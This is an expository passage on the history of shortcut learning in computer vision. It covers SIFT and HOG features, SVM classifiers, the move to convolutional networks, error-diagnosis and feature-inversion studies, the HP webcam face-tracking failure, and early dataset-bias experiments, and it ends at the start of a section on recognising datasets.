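# Shortcut learning in computer vision before and after learned features replaced SIFT and HOG

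## From hand-designed to learned image features, 1999–2012

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system learns a decision rule from its training examples that works on the usual test images but fails when conditions change. A common example is a cow detector that responds to grass. Researchers have studied shortcut learning mostly in neural networks, and mostly since 2012, when these networks began to displace earlier methods of image recognition. But the earlier methods also learned from examples. Judging whether they had the same weakness requires knowing what they computed and which part of that computation they learned from data.

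A digital image is a grid of brightness values, which are a poor basis for recognition because nearly all of them change if the camera moves slightly or the light dims. Researchers therefore designed formulas that convert the grid into a list of more stable measurements, called engineered features, and used a learning algorithm to find a rule that maps the list to a label such as "cow" or "pedestrian". In the systems that took over after 2012, training also sets the parameters of the measurements, so these are called learned features. The two best-known engineered features, SIFT and HOG, both describe edges.

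### SIFT and HOG

Lowe published a first version of SIFT (Scale Invariant Feature Transform) in 1999 and the standard account in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004). He wanted to find the same object or scene again in a second photograph. The method first searches the image for keypoints, small spots that stand out from their surroundings at some level of blur. An image of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 of them. Each keypoint has a position, a scale, a dominant edge direction, and a descriptor that summarizes the patch around it.

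1. Take the copy of the image whose blur matches the keypoint's scale, and lay a grid of 16 by 16 sample points over the patch, turned to line up with the dominant direction.
2. At each sample point, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and do the same vertically. If the two differences are a and b, the gradient there has strength √(a² + b²) and a direction whose tangent is b/a. Points far from the centre count for less.
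3. Divide the grid into 4 by 4 cells. Within each cell, add up the gradient strengths separately for eight directions. A gradient that lies between two directions or two cells contributes a part to each, so that a slight shift of the patch does not make the numbers jump.
4. Write the sums in one list: 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
5. Scale the list to length 1, cut every entry above 0.2 down to 0.2, and scale to length 1 again.

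Steps 2 and 5 provide most of the tolerance to lighting. Adding the same brightness everywhere doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels, and changing the contrast multiplies them all by one factor, which the scaling cancels. The cap handles cases where a few gradients grow out of proportion, such as when the camera saturates or light strikes two sides of an object unequally. For example, if one entry is 0.6 and all the others are below 0.2, that entry makes up 36% of the list's squared length before the cap, and about 6% after the cap and the second scaling.

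Lowe found the value 0.2 by trial, on pictures of the same solid objects under different lighting. He chose the 4 by 4 cells and eight directions by checking how often a descriptor was matched correctly among 40,000 others when the surface was tilted by 50 degrees. Data therefore influenced the design, but Lowe was testing whether a patch could be found again, not whether cows could be told from horses. The formula computes the 128 numbers the same way for a patch of grass as for a patch of cow.

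This did little harm in Lowe's own recognition system. The program compared each feature of a new image with stored features of known objects, and it accepted an object only if at least three matches agreed on the object's position, size and orientation. It discarded most background features because they had no consistent matches.

Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) apply much the same arithmetic to a whole window instead of to scattered patches. Dalal and Triggs introduced HOG in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) to find people in images. The detector slides a window across the picture at several sizes and checks at each position whether the window contains a person. Tomasi's course notes, *Histograms of Oriented Gradients*, work through the calculation for a window 64 pixels wide and 128 tall.

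The program computes a gradient at every pixel and treats opposite directions as the same, so a dark coat against a light wall gives the same result as a light coat against a dark wall. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, eight across and sixteen down, and sums the gradient strengths in each cell into nine direction bins, each 20 degrees wide. A pixel whose gradient points at 77 degrees lies between the bins centred on 70 and 90, so 65% of its strength goes to the first and 35% to the second. To adjust for contrast, the program groups the cells into blocks of two by two and divides the 36 numbers in each block by the length of the vector they form. The blocks overlap, each starting one cell after the last, so 7 fit across the window and 15 fit down it. This gives 15 × 7 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers for the window. Each interior cell appears four times, scaled against a different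 set of neighbours each time.

Tomasi describes the purpose of HOG as removing whatever is irrelevant to the decision, such as the colours of clothing, and keeping what distinguishes a person from anything else. Dalal and Triggs used it to reach near-perfect separation on MIT's existing pedestrian database, so they assembled a harder one, with more than 1,800 annotated images of people in varied poses and against varied backgrounds.

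### From descriptors to a decision

Neither descriptor decides anything. In most systems of the period that job fell to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier which in its simplest, linear form multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and looks at the sign of the total:

f(x) = sign(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of features, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is the offset. Training chooses w and b from labelled examples so that the boundary between the two classes is as far as possible from the nearest example on either side, with a penalty for examples on the wrong side. On the HOG window above, a linear SVM has 3,780 weights. A large positive weight means that a strong edge in a particular direction and place pushes the answer towards "person". The algorithm, rather than a person, sets these weights, using whatever values separate the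 training images.

An SVM requires inputs of equal length. A HOG window always has the same number of features, but the number of SIFT descriptors varies from image to image. Csurka, Dance and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, borrowed a solution from text classification, where a program can sort documents by counting words and ignoring their order. They clustered SIFT descriptors from training images into 1,000 groups of similar patches, called "visual words". To describe a new image, the program assigns each descriptor to the nearest group and counts how many fall into each, which gives a list of 1,000 counts whatever the size of the image. Csurka and colleagues warned that the words need not correspond to anything nameable, such as an eye or a car wheel.

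Csurka and colleagues tested the visual-word method on 1,776 photographs of seven classes: faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books. Naïve Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, got 28% of the images wrong, while a linear SVM using the same counts got 15% wrong. But accuracy on phones fell from 70% with Naïve Bayes to 55% with the SVM, which classified 34% of them as faces. Csurka and colleagues attributed the increased confusion with faces to the make-up of the training set, in which 792 of the 1,776 pictures showed faces. Both classifiers used the same visual words, so the difference came entirely from how each learned to use them.

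The paper also shows images that the system labelled correctly although most of the keypoints lay on the background. These may show robustness to clutter, as Csurka and colleagues argue, but a classifier that used the background could equally have produced them. Unlike Lowe's matching scheme, a bag of visual words has no step that discards features off the object, so the counts include features from the whole frame. In the lecture slides *Bag-of-features for category classification*, Schmid attributes the SVM's success to its learning high weights for foreground words and low weights for background words. That holds when the background is unrelated to the class. But if bikes mostly stand in front of brick walls in the training set and the other classes do not, words for brick help to separate the examples, and the training procedure does not favour low weights for them.

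The Fisher vector, a later refinement, keeps more information per visual word. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, replace the clusters with a mixture of Gaussians, that is, K overlapping bell-shaped clouds fitted to descriptors from many images. Each cloud has a weight wₖ, a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ. For a new image with descriptors x₁ to x_T, the program works out the degree γₜ(k) to which descriptor t belongs to cloud k, and then records how the image's descriptors deviate from the cloud. For the mean, the record is

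(1/√wₖ) Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ

divided by the number of descriptors T. There is a similar expression for the spread, and a single number for how many descriptors the cloud attracts. If a descriptor has D numbers, this makes 2D + 1 per cloud and (2D + 1)K in all. With 128-number SIFT descriptors and 256 clouds, the list has 65,792 entries. Keeping only the single number per cloud gives back, in essence, the bag of visual words. The longer list costs more to store but does well with a plain linear SVM, which is quick to train even on millions of images.

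Sánchez and colleagues argue that part of an image adds almost nothing to the Fisher vector if its descriptors are distributed as they are across images in general. The mixture already fits those descriptors, so their deviations cancel out. Rescaling the vector to length 1 then removes the effect of how large that part was. This removes background that all images share, but not background such as water under a boat, which fills some images and is absent from others. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, later found a Fisher vector system that recognised boats mainly by the water.

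### What a convolutional network replaces

A convolutional network (CNN) does not use a separate descriptor. Schmid's slides divide its layers into four operations. In the first, convolution, a filter (a small grid of numbers) slides across the image, and at each position the program multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The program then applies a simple non-linear function, commonly one that turns negative results into zero. Pooling merges neighbouring results into one, and normalisation evens out the scale of the results. The next layer applies its own filters to this output, and the final layers turn the result into a score for each class.

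HOG has nearly the same parts as a CNN. Its gradient is a filter with the values −1, 0 and 1, the sorting into direction bins is a non-linear step, the sum over a cell is pooling, and the block adjustment is normalisation. Dalal and Triggs fixed the filter values in advance, whereas a CNN's filters start out random and training adjusts all of them, together with the final weights, in whatever way reduces the errors on the training images. People still choose the number of layers and the size of the filters, but training determines what the filters respond to.

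Learning features takes a great many examples. These came from ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled images, and the yearly competition based on it. In 2010 the competition used 1.4 million images in 1,000 classes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won it by a wide margin with a CNN now known as AlexNet, against entries that relied on engineered features. Schmid gives AlexNet's size as seven hidden layers, 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. By comparison, a linear SVM on a HOG window has fewer than 4,000 parameters. Schmid also credits graphics processors with a fifty-fold gain in speed over ordinary processors.

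PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller benchmark, allows a comparison over a longer period. It has 20 classes, 5,011 training images and 4,952 test images. For each class, the system ranks the test images by score, and average precision measures how high the images containing that class rank. The main result is the mean over all classes, out of 100. The 2007 winner combined bag-of-words counts from several kinds of descriptor in a non-linear SVM and reached 59.4. Schmid lists 62.2 and 63.5 for two systems from 2009 and 66.3 for one from 2012. A CNN by Maxime Oquab and colleagues reached 77.7 in 2014. Scores had risen about 7 points in the five years to 2012, and the CNN added 11 more. The comparison somewhat favours the CNN, because it had first learned its filters on ImageNet, but few researchers went back to engineered features after such results.

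The move to learned features changed shortcut learning less than it may seem, because classifiers built on engineered features could also learn shortcuts. Engineered features did rule out some shortcuts in advance, since people decided what a system could measure. Csurka and colleagues used a form of SIFT that works on brightness alone, so their classifier could not use colour, and a plain bag of visual words cannot use position because it doesn't record it. But the weights on the remaining measurements came from the training data, as they do in a CNN. Nobody told a 2007 system to use the cow and ignore the meadow, and its design offered no obvious way to do so.

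### What a shortcut is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The trained network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the stars and moons appear elsewhere, because it learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

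They then sort the possible decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

- All rules, including useless ones. "Say *star* whenever there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too.
- Rules that solve the training set. Some of these do so by fitting accidents of the particular pictures and fail on any new ones, which is ordinary overfitting.
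- Rules that also solve an i.i.d. test. Shape belongs here, but so does location, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
- The intended rule, which goes on working when location or size changes. Here that is shape.

Shortcuts are the rules in the third set that are not in the fourth. An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test uses images from the same source as the training images, usually because someone has split one collection at random. An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test uses images that differ systematically from the training images.

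An i.i.d. test is good at detecting overfitting but can barely detect shortcuts. If a rule based on shape and a rule based on location give different answers on 2% of the images from some source, their accuracies on that source can differ by at most 2 percentage points, whatever the right answers are. In the toy problem the two rules never disagree, so their accuracies are equal. A larger test set from the same source only measures that small difference more precisely. VOC 2007 has this limitation because its organisers drew the images at random from a single download from the photo site Flickr. The rise from 59.4 to 77.7 is real progress on photographs of that kind, but it doesn't show what in the images either system relied on.

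An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test helps because it uses images on which the possible rules give different answers, but somebody has to think of the right images. Pictures with stars and moons of random size would expose a rule that counts white pixels, but a rule based on location would still pass. The data also don't show which rule is the right one. Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that for complex problems people mostly can't write it down, which is why they turned to learning from examples. The design of the system can sometimes rule out a shortcut that the data leave open. The network in the toy example was fully connected, meaning that it had a separate weight for every pixel position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, but such a network could still have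 counted the white pixels.

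## How failures were traced in SIFT and HOG systems, 2008–2013

A detector built on engineered features works in stages, and a person can inspect the output of each stage, such as a list of edge strengths, a map of likely heads and feet, or a set of boxes with scores. Between 2008 and 2013, researchers used this to trace failures by having people take over individual stages, sorting the errors by type, and turning lists of features back into pictures.

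Much of this work examined the same program, the deformable part model (DPM) of Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues, which extends the HOG pedestrian detector. One HOG template, the root, covers the whole object coarsely, and six or eight smaller templates cover parts of it in finer detail. An SVM sets the weights in all of them. A part may lie away from its usual place, at a cost. In one version, part i at position (x, y) scores

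sᵢ(x, y) = ŝᵢ(x, y) − (aᵢΔx + bᵢΔy + cᵢΔx² + dᵢΔy²)

where ŝᵢ is how well the template matches the HOG features there, Δx and Δy are the distances from the usual place, and training sets the four coefficients. The program takes the best position for each part and adds up the scores. In a last step, non-maximal suppression, it discards any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much.

### People in place of a stage

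People recognise objects far better than the systems of that period did. They might learn better from examples, have seen more examples, or extract better features. In *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, Parikh and Zitnick (2010) tried to separate these explanations by giving workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the same feature lists as the machines. The workers saw each list as a heat map, a grid of squares coloured to represent the numbers, because a photograph would have let them draw on what they already knew about horses or kitchens. They had to work out the classes of new grids from some labelled ones.

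The workers were consistently less accurate than the best of ten machine classifiers, and about as accurate as simple ones such as nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Their accuracy levelled off after four to sixteen training examples, while the machines kept improving. In the machine experiments, the choice of features affected accuracy more than the algorithm or the amount of data did. When Parikh and Zitnick replaced the computed features with yes-or-no attributes that people supplied, such as "round", "furry" or "has a head", both workers and machines did much better on the PASCAL images.

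The features looked like the bottleneck, but the evidence about human learning is weaker than the evidence about features. On one task, the workers scored 34% when the numbers appeared as coloured bars and 50% when they appeared as a heat map. In *Human-Debugging of Machines*, a short account of the method, Parikh and Zitnick concede that such displays may not engage people's natural way of seeing. The comparison between kinds of feature doesn't have this problem, since it also holds for the machines alone.

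Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, then applied the idea to the separate stages of a part-based detector. They used 50 images from INRIA, Dalal and Triggs's pedestrian dataset, and 100 from PASCAL VOC 2007. The machine alone reached an average precision (AP) of 0.71 on the INRIA images and 0.46 on the PASCAL images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To replace the part detector, the researchers cut the images into small overlapping patches and showed each patch, out of context, to ten workers, who labelled it as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, some other part of a person, or no person. The program then combined these labels with its own model of how parts are arranged. To replace that spatial model instead, they showed workers patterns of coloured blobs (red for heads, blue for torsos and so on) and asked whether the arrangement represented a person.

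Parikh and Zitnick concluded that part detection was the weakest link. Having people label the parts raised AP by as much as 0.24 on the PASCAL images, while having them judge the arrangement of the parts made no consistent difference. Having people rather than the program choose the final boxes, with the whole image in view, raised AP by up to 0.15.

They also varied what the workers could see. Removing colour or lowering the resolution made little difference, but workers did significantly worse, especially on PASCAL, when they saw windows cut out of the image and reduced to normalised gradients, which are close to the information HOG starts from. Workers who saw the whole gradient image still found people reliably because the surroundings helped them. Parikh, Zitnick and Tsuhan Chen had reported a similar effect in 2008. So people also rely on context when the object is hard to make out.

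In this kind of study, the "weakest" stage is the weakest given the other stages. In some images, nearly perfect human part labels still led to a wrong detection, because the workers hadn't been asked to tell left limbs from right ones and the machine's spatial model could not handle the symmetry. People doing the whole task also did better than every mixture of human and machine stages, so Parikh and Zitnick suggest that human vision may not follow this sequence at all.

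### Sorting the errors

Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), left the detector whole and classified its mistakes on VOC 2007. A detector returns boxes, and the benchmark measures the overlap between a box and a labelled object as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A box with an overlap of at least 0.5 is correct, unless another box has already claimed the object. Hoiem and colleagues put every false alarm into one of four categories:

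- Localisation: the box overlaps an object of the right class by 0.1 to 0.5, or repeats a detection.
- Similar class: the box overlaps an object of a related class by at least 0.1, as when a dog detector picks out a cat. All animals, including people, count as related, as do all vehicles.
- Other class: the box overlaps some other labelled object by at least 0.1.
- Background: everything else, including objects that nobody labelled.

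For a class with N objects in the test set, they looked at the false alarms among the N most confident detections. They compared the DPM with a detector by Andrea Vedaldi and colleagues that feeds visual words, edge histograms and other features into a series of SVMs. These are the shares of each type of error, in per cent:

| Objects | Detector | Localisation | Similar class | Other class | Background |
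|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | DPM | 17 | 51 | 10 | 22 |
| Animals | Vedaldi | 22 | 63 | 6 | 9 |
| Vehicles | DPM | 36 | 30 | 11 | 23 |
| Vehicles | Vedaldi | 31 | 32 | 13 | 24 |
| Furniture | DPM | 19 | 17 | 35 | 29 |
| Furniture | Vedaldi | 21 | 16 | 40 | 23 |
| People | DPM | 56 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| People | Vedaldi | 50 | 11 | 15 | 24 |

Confusion with background accounts for less than a third of the errors in every case. Removing all the background errors would have raised average precision (AP) by only about 0.02 for animals and 0.04 for vehicles. The gains are small partly because precision is the number of correct detections divided by all detections. If 60 of 100 detections are correct and 9 of the 40 false ones lie on background, removing those 9 raises precision from 60% to 60/91, or 66%.

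Some of the confusions made sense given the features. The DPM's bottle detector very often mistook people for bottles, which have similar outlines. Hoiem and colleagues also found that plain AP ranks classes misleadingly, since precision rises with the number of objects in the test set. The DPM scored 0.41 on people and 0.21 on cows, but the test set has 4,528 people and 244 cows. With the number of objects held constant across classes, people scored 0.21 and cows 0.31.

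The low background figures don't rule out that these detectors relied on backgrounds, because the categories record where a false box fell, not which features gave it a high score. Suppose a cow detector gives weight to the edges that grass makes along the bottom of the window. If most cows in the test set stand on grass, this helps it find cows, and correct detections don't appear in the table. A false alarm on a horse in the same meadow would count as a similar class, and only one on an empty stretch of meadow would count as background. For the DPM's cow detector, 71% of the top false alarms fell on similar classes, which is consistent with confusing the shapes of animals but also with partly relying on grass.

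### Turning HOG back into pictures

In *HOGgles* (2013), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues looked in HOG features for the reason a detector would mistake a patch of sea for a car, which error categories don't explain. They converted HOG descriptors back into images. Many different images have the same descriptor, so no formula can recover the original. Their best method instead learns which image patterns usually go with which HOG patterns.

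It uses two matched dictionaries of about 1,000 entries each. The columns of a matrix U are small pieces of grey image, and the columns of a matrix V are the corresponding pieces of HOG descriptor. Training on about a million patches adjusts U and V together so that a single list of coefficients α rebuilds both the image x and its descriptor y:

x ≈ Uα and y ≈ Vα

To invert a new descriptor y, the program searches for the α that minimizes ‖Vα − y‖², with a limit on the sum of the absolute values in α so that it combines only a few dictionary entries. It then outputs Uα as the picture. This takes less than two seconds. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues explain in their 2012 preprint, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, that the dictionaries cover only blocks of 5 by 5 cells, so the program inverts a larger window in overlapping pieces and averages them.

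Vondrick and colleagues tested whether people could recognise objects in the inversions. Mechanical Turk workers saw inversions of 2,000 objects from VOC 2011 and chose among 20 classes, so guessing would give 5%. They got 38% right with the paired dictionaries and 19% with the usual way of drawing HOG, a grid of small star-shaped glyphs. Doctoral students in computer vision at MIT got only 23% with the same glyphs. Another inversion method came closer to the original pixels, but its pictures were blurred and workers recognised just 28% of them. Detectors mostly did badly on the same classes that people found hard in the inversions, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

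"HOGgles: Visualizing Object Detection Features" inverted the DPM's most confident false alarms on VOC 2007, turning their HOG features back into images. The errors make no sense in the original photographs, where the chair detector had picked out buses and the person detector had picked out cherries, but the inversions look like chairs and people. Part of the explanation is HOG's contrast adjustment, which amplifies faint edges in dark areas. In one photograph, a man stands in a dark room with nothing visible behind him, but the inversion shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair.

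Vondrick and colleagues inferred from this that "the features are to blame" for these false alarms, and that a better learning algorithm or more data would probably not remove them.

### Whether the features were to blame

If two images have exactly the same HOG descriptor, any classifier that receives only the descriptor must give both the same answer, however much data it was trained on. The false alarms resembled true objects in the reconstructed pictures, but descriptors that produce similar pictures can still differ, and a classifier can use the difference.

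The pictures also contain details that HOG didn't record. When Vondrick and colleagues trained the dictionaries on colour images, the inversions often showed grass and sky in the right colours, although HOG doesn't explicitly encode colour. The dictionaries had learned which edge patterns usually occur with green. They could have turned an ambiguous set of edges into a plausible car in the same way.

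A second experiment gives a better measure. Vondrick and colleagues had 25 workers judge each of about 5,000 windows per class from HOG inversions alone, and compared the resulting AP with the DPM's:

| Class | People with HOG inversions | DPM |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Workers who saw the original photographs of the chair windows reached 0.96. The drop from 0.96 to 0.63 shows how much HOG and the inversion together lose, and it supports the claim about features. The cat results count partly against it, because people did much better than the DPM with no more information than HOG supplied. The test favoured people somewhat, because the windows were the DPM's top detections, so any wrong ones were already its mistakes. People also know from elsewhere what cats look like. Still, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues,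 in *Do we need more training data or better models for object detection?* (2012), had found without using inversions that better models of the object could improve linear classifiers on the existing features. More data also helped, but only with careful tuning and treatment of faulty examples.

Learned features soon provided a stronger test. *Rich Feature Hierarchies for Accurate Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue and colleagues, 2014) introduced R-CNN, which computes features with a convolutional network for some 2,000 candidate regions per image and scores them with linear SVMs. On VOC 2007, R-CNN reached a mean AP of 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the latest DPM. The final classifier was still a linear SVM, so a more sophisticated classifier can't explain the gain. R-CNN also chose its candidate regions differently, which may explain some of the gain,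 but the features probably explain most of it. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) cites this work as confirmation that detection needed richer features.

The claim that more data would not help held only while the features stayed fixed. R-CNN's network learned its features by first training on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs. More data helped a great deal once it could change the features as well as the weights. Whether R-CNN still mistook that particular patch of sea for a car can't be determined from averages over 20 classes.

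These false alarms occurred because the HOG descriptor had discarded the information that distinguishes sea from cars. A shortcut would have relied on sea appearing with cars in the training set, and nothing in the *HOGgles* results suggests that it did. A feature set that keeps more information prevents such confusion, but it also gives the classifier more spurious cues to choose from.

### A face tracker on sale

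In December 2009 a white woman and her Black male colleague posted a video about the webcam on an HP computer. Its software was supposed to turn and zoom the picture to follow the user's face. It followed the woman but stopped when the man took her place. HP replied on its blog that the software used standard algorithms that measure the difference in contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose. The company said the software might have trouble when there was too little light on the face.

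HP's explanation is physically plausible. In an invented example, a light cheek reflects 60% of the light and the area around the eye 30%, while on a darker face the figures are 20% and 10%. Under 100 units of light the differences are 30 and 10 units, and under 50 units they are 15 and 5. A rule that requires a difference of 8 accepts both faces in the brighter light, but only the lighter face in the dimmer light. Poor lighting therefore matters in combination with skin tone and a rule that measures differences. It can't be the only cause, because both people sat in front of the same camera in the same room.

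But on both faces the cheek is twice as bright as the eye. A program that first divides by the overall contrast of the window would treat the two faces alike, unless the difference between cheek and eye was so small that camera noise hid it. The face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 adjusts for contrast in this way, and one of its main features compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, much as HP described. If HP's software worked like that, dim light should have mattered less than HP's account implies.

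In that detector, training on example faces selects the features and sets their thresholds. If the examples included few dark faces in poor light, the thresholds would work better for light faces, even with the same formula. HP's explanation covered only the measurement. Determining whether the measurement or the training examples caused the failure would have required retraining the detector on a different mix of faces and testing both versions under the same lighting. Discovering the failure would have required only a trial with darker faces in a dim room before the product went on sale.

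### What the formula left open, and which tools survived

In every system of the period, the published feature formula determined which images a classifier could not tell apart, but not which of the remaining differences it used. Suppose that in the training images the edge of a leg and the edge of a pavement always appear together and equally strongly. Any two weights with the same sum then fit the data equally well, and an SVM, which prefers small squared weights, splits the sum equally between them. A person standing in a field, where there is no pavement edge, gets only half the score that the two edges contributed in training.

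In principle, one can read a classifier's weights to see what it relies on. Vondrick and colleagues inverted the positive weights of trained DPMs and got pictures in which the class was usually recognisable. But a horizontal edge at the bottom of a detection window could come from a shoe or a kerb, and the weights don't distinguish the two. Even a linear classifier is hard to interpret when it has 3,780 weights on overlapping, correlated measurements. Researchers made more progress by comparing datasets, and later by using heatmaps of single decisions.

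Of the tools described here, Hoiem's categories transferred best to learned features, because they require only a detector's boxes and the correct labels. Girshick and colleagues applied them to R-CNN and found that, compared with the DPM, a larger share of its errors came from badly placed boxes and a smaller share from confusion with background or other classes. They therefore added a step that corrects the boxes, which raised the mean AP from 0.54 to 0.585. Hoiem and colleagues posted corrections to the software in 2014 and 2017, after other researchers reported faults. *Pose Estimation Errors, the Ultimate Diagnosis* (2016) extended the approach to programs that estimate which way an object is facing. Northeastern University's *Diagnosing Human-Object Interaction Detectors* describes a later toolbox that corrects one type of error at a time and measures how much the score improves.

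Replacing a stage with people was harder in convolutional networks. A worker can label a patch as a foot, but a network's middle layers produce hundreds of maps with no agreed names, so there is no obvious task to give the worker. Inversion still worked because it needs only pairs of images and features. In 2015 Vondrick and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. The resulting pictures were blurred but kept rough shapes and colours, so colour was still available to the later layers, whether or not they used it.

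## Dataset bias and background cues found before deep learning, 2005–2012

Researchers could inspect a detector's stages and invert its features to see what a descriptor had lost, but these methods didn't show whether a cow detector was using the cow or the meadow. Finding out requires changing the background but not the object, or testing the classifier on photographs that other people collected. Researchers had done both by 2011, a year before AlexNet.

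### Swapping the background

A bag of visual words includes features from the road under a car as well as from the car itself. In *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories* (2007), Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues measured the contributions of object and background separately, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They first described the experiment in a 2005 technical report with the same title.

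Zhang and colleagues used images from the 2005 PASCAL challenge, whose four classes are bicycles, motorbikes, cars and people. The organisers had marked where the object was in each image, so the researchers could separate the SIFT descriptors inside the marked region from those outside it. They kept each object's descriptors and replaced the background ones. In one variant, the replacements came from another image chosen at random, so a person might get the surroundings of a car. In the other, they came from a fixed camera pointed at trees and clouds. The classifier ignores the position of descriptors, so replacing the background descriptors has much the same effect as replacing the scenery itself.

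The backgrounds carried information about the class. On the easier of the challenge's two test sets, an SVM given only background descriptors could often identify the object. On the harder set it did much worse, and for bicycles it was close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues give the less informative backgrounds as one reason the second set was harder. Their full system, which used a second descriptor as well as SIFT, found 90% of the bicycles in the first set and 68% in the second, at the threshold where the miss and false-alarm rates were equal.

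But the classifier did not need information from the background. It did best when Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on object descriptors alone, and adding the original backgrounds made it worse. A classifier trained on images with shuffled backgrounds also did as well on the original test images as one trained on the originals, even though it could not have learned which surroundings go with which object. Zhang and colleagues concluded that features on the object play the key role.

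One result fits that conclusion less well. The classifier trained on original images did much worse when the test images had shuffled backgrounds, as one would expect if it had relied on the background. Zhang and colleagues argued instead that shuffled images are harder to classify, since they also gave the lowest scores when the classifier had trained on them. Comparing the two classifiers on the same shuffled images would help separate these explanations, but they don't discuss that comparison. They advised training on the most varied backgrounds available, because classifiers trained on bare objects or on one constant scene did worse on ordinary photographs.

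In 2009 Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha, in *What is the Spatial Extent of an Object?*, repeated part of the experiment on the larger PASCAL VOC 2007. They counted a patch as part of the object if it touched the object's bounding box at all, and as context otherwise. These are the results in average precision (AP):

| Patches used | Mean of 20 classes | Boat | Horse | Bicycle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
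| All, in one count | 0.461 | 0.623 | 0.692 | 0.462 | 0.690 |
| Context only | 0.319 | 0.555 | 0.564 | 0.178 | 0.431 |
| Object only | 0.536 | 0.574 | 0.568 | 0.621 | 0.813 |
| Object and context, counted separately | 0.584 | 0.696 | 0.690 | 0.610 | 0.807 |

A classifier that saw only the surroundings of boats did nearly as well as one that saw only the boats. Uijlings and colleagues concluded that context matters and that the earlier result of Zhang and colleagues did not generalise. The two studies agree more than this suggests. Counting context separately from the object left the mean AP at 0.72 for the four classes that Zhang and colleagues had used, and raised it from 0.49 to 0.55 for the other sixteen. In both studies, counting object and background features together gave worse results than using the object alone, probably because background patches swamp the object's.

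Uijlings and colleagues also inspected the images and found that most of the horse photographs came either from one jumping contest or from a single photographer, whose name appears on them in white letters. Researchers noticed the name again once they had heatmaps. Uijlings and colleagues mentioned this as a peculiarity of one class. They regarded context as helpful, and it was, because boats appeared on water in both the training and test images. They didn't test their classifier on objects outside their usual context, such as a boat in a car park.

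### Warnings about the benchmarks

In 2006 Jean Ponce and twelve colleagues, including all four members of Zhang's group, raised concerns about the field's images in a chapter titled *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) cites the chapter for two warnings. The first is about "creeping overfitting", which happens when a whole field tunes its algorithms to one benchmark for years and the algorithms come to fit that benchmark's peculiarities. The PASCAL organisers guarded against this by changing the images every year up to 2007 and withholding the test set from 2008 onward. Neither measure removes shortcuts, since the new photographs come from the same source.

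The second warning was that researchers should stop using Caltech 101, a popular set of 9,144 images in 101 object classes and one background class. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested how much a good score on Caltech 101 meant. They built a model that they expected to fail, based on V1, the first area of the visual cortex. It has 96 fixed filters, each responding to stripes of a certain direction and width. The model adjusts for local contrast before and after filtering, clips the filter outputs to between 0 and 1, and passes the result to a linear classifier. Like HOG, it measures edges in different directions. It has no mechanism for recognising an object that has moved, turned or changed size.

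The model classified 61% of the Caltech 101 images correctly after training on 15 examples per class, and 67% after training on 30. Random guessing would get less than 1% right, and the same classifier trained on raw pixels reached 16% and 17%. The model matched or beat the five leading systems that Pinto and colleagues compared it with, some of which had complex mechanisms for handling changes in position and size.

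They then tested it on a task that should have been easier, telling cars from planes in computer-generated pictures. Using 3D models let them control position, size and viewing angle exactly. As they increased the variation, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. At one of the levels of variation where accuracy was poor, using about fifteen times as many training images raised it by only 2.7 percentage points.

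The type of background stayed the same throughout this test, so a change of background can't explain the decline. The model's success on Caltech 101 must have depended at least partly on how people had composed the photographs, with objects in similar positions and at similar sizes. Backgrounds also vary with the class in Caltech 101, and the experiment doesn't show how much composition and background each contributed. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation* later used the same model's score as a lower bound on the trivial regularity in a test set. By then, the model had also matched purpose-built systems on several standard face datasets.

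### Name That Dataset

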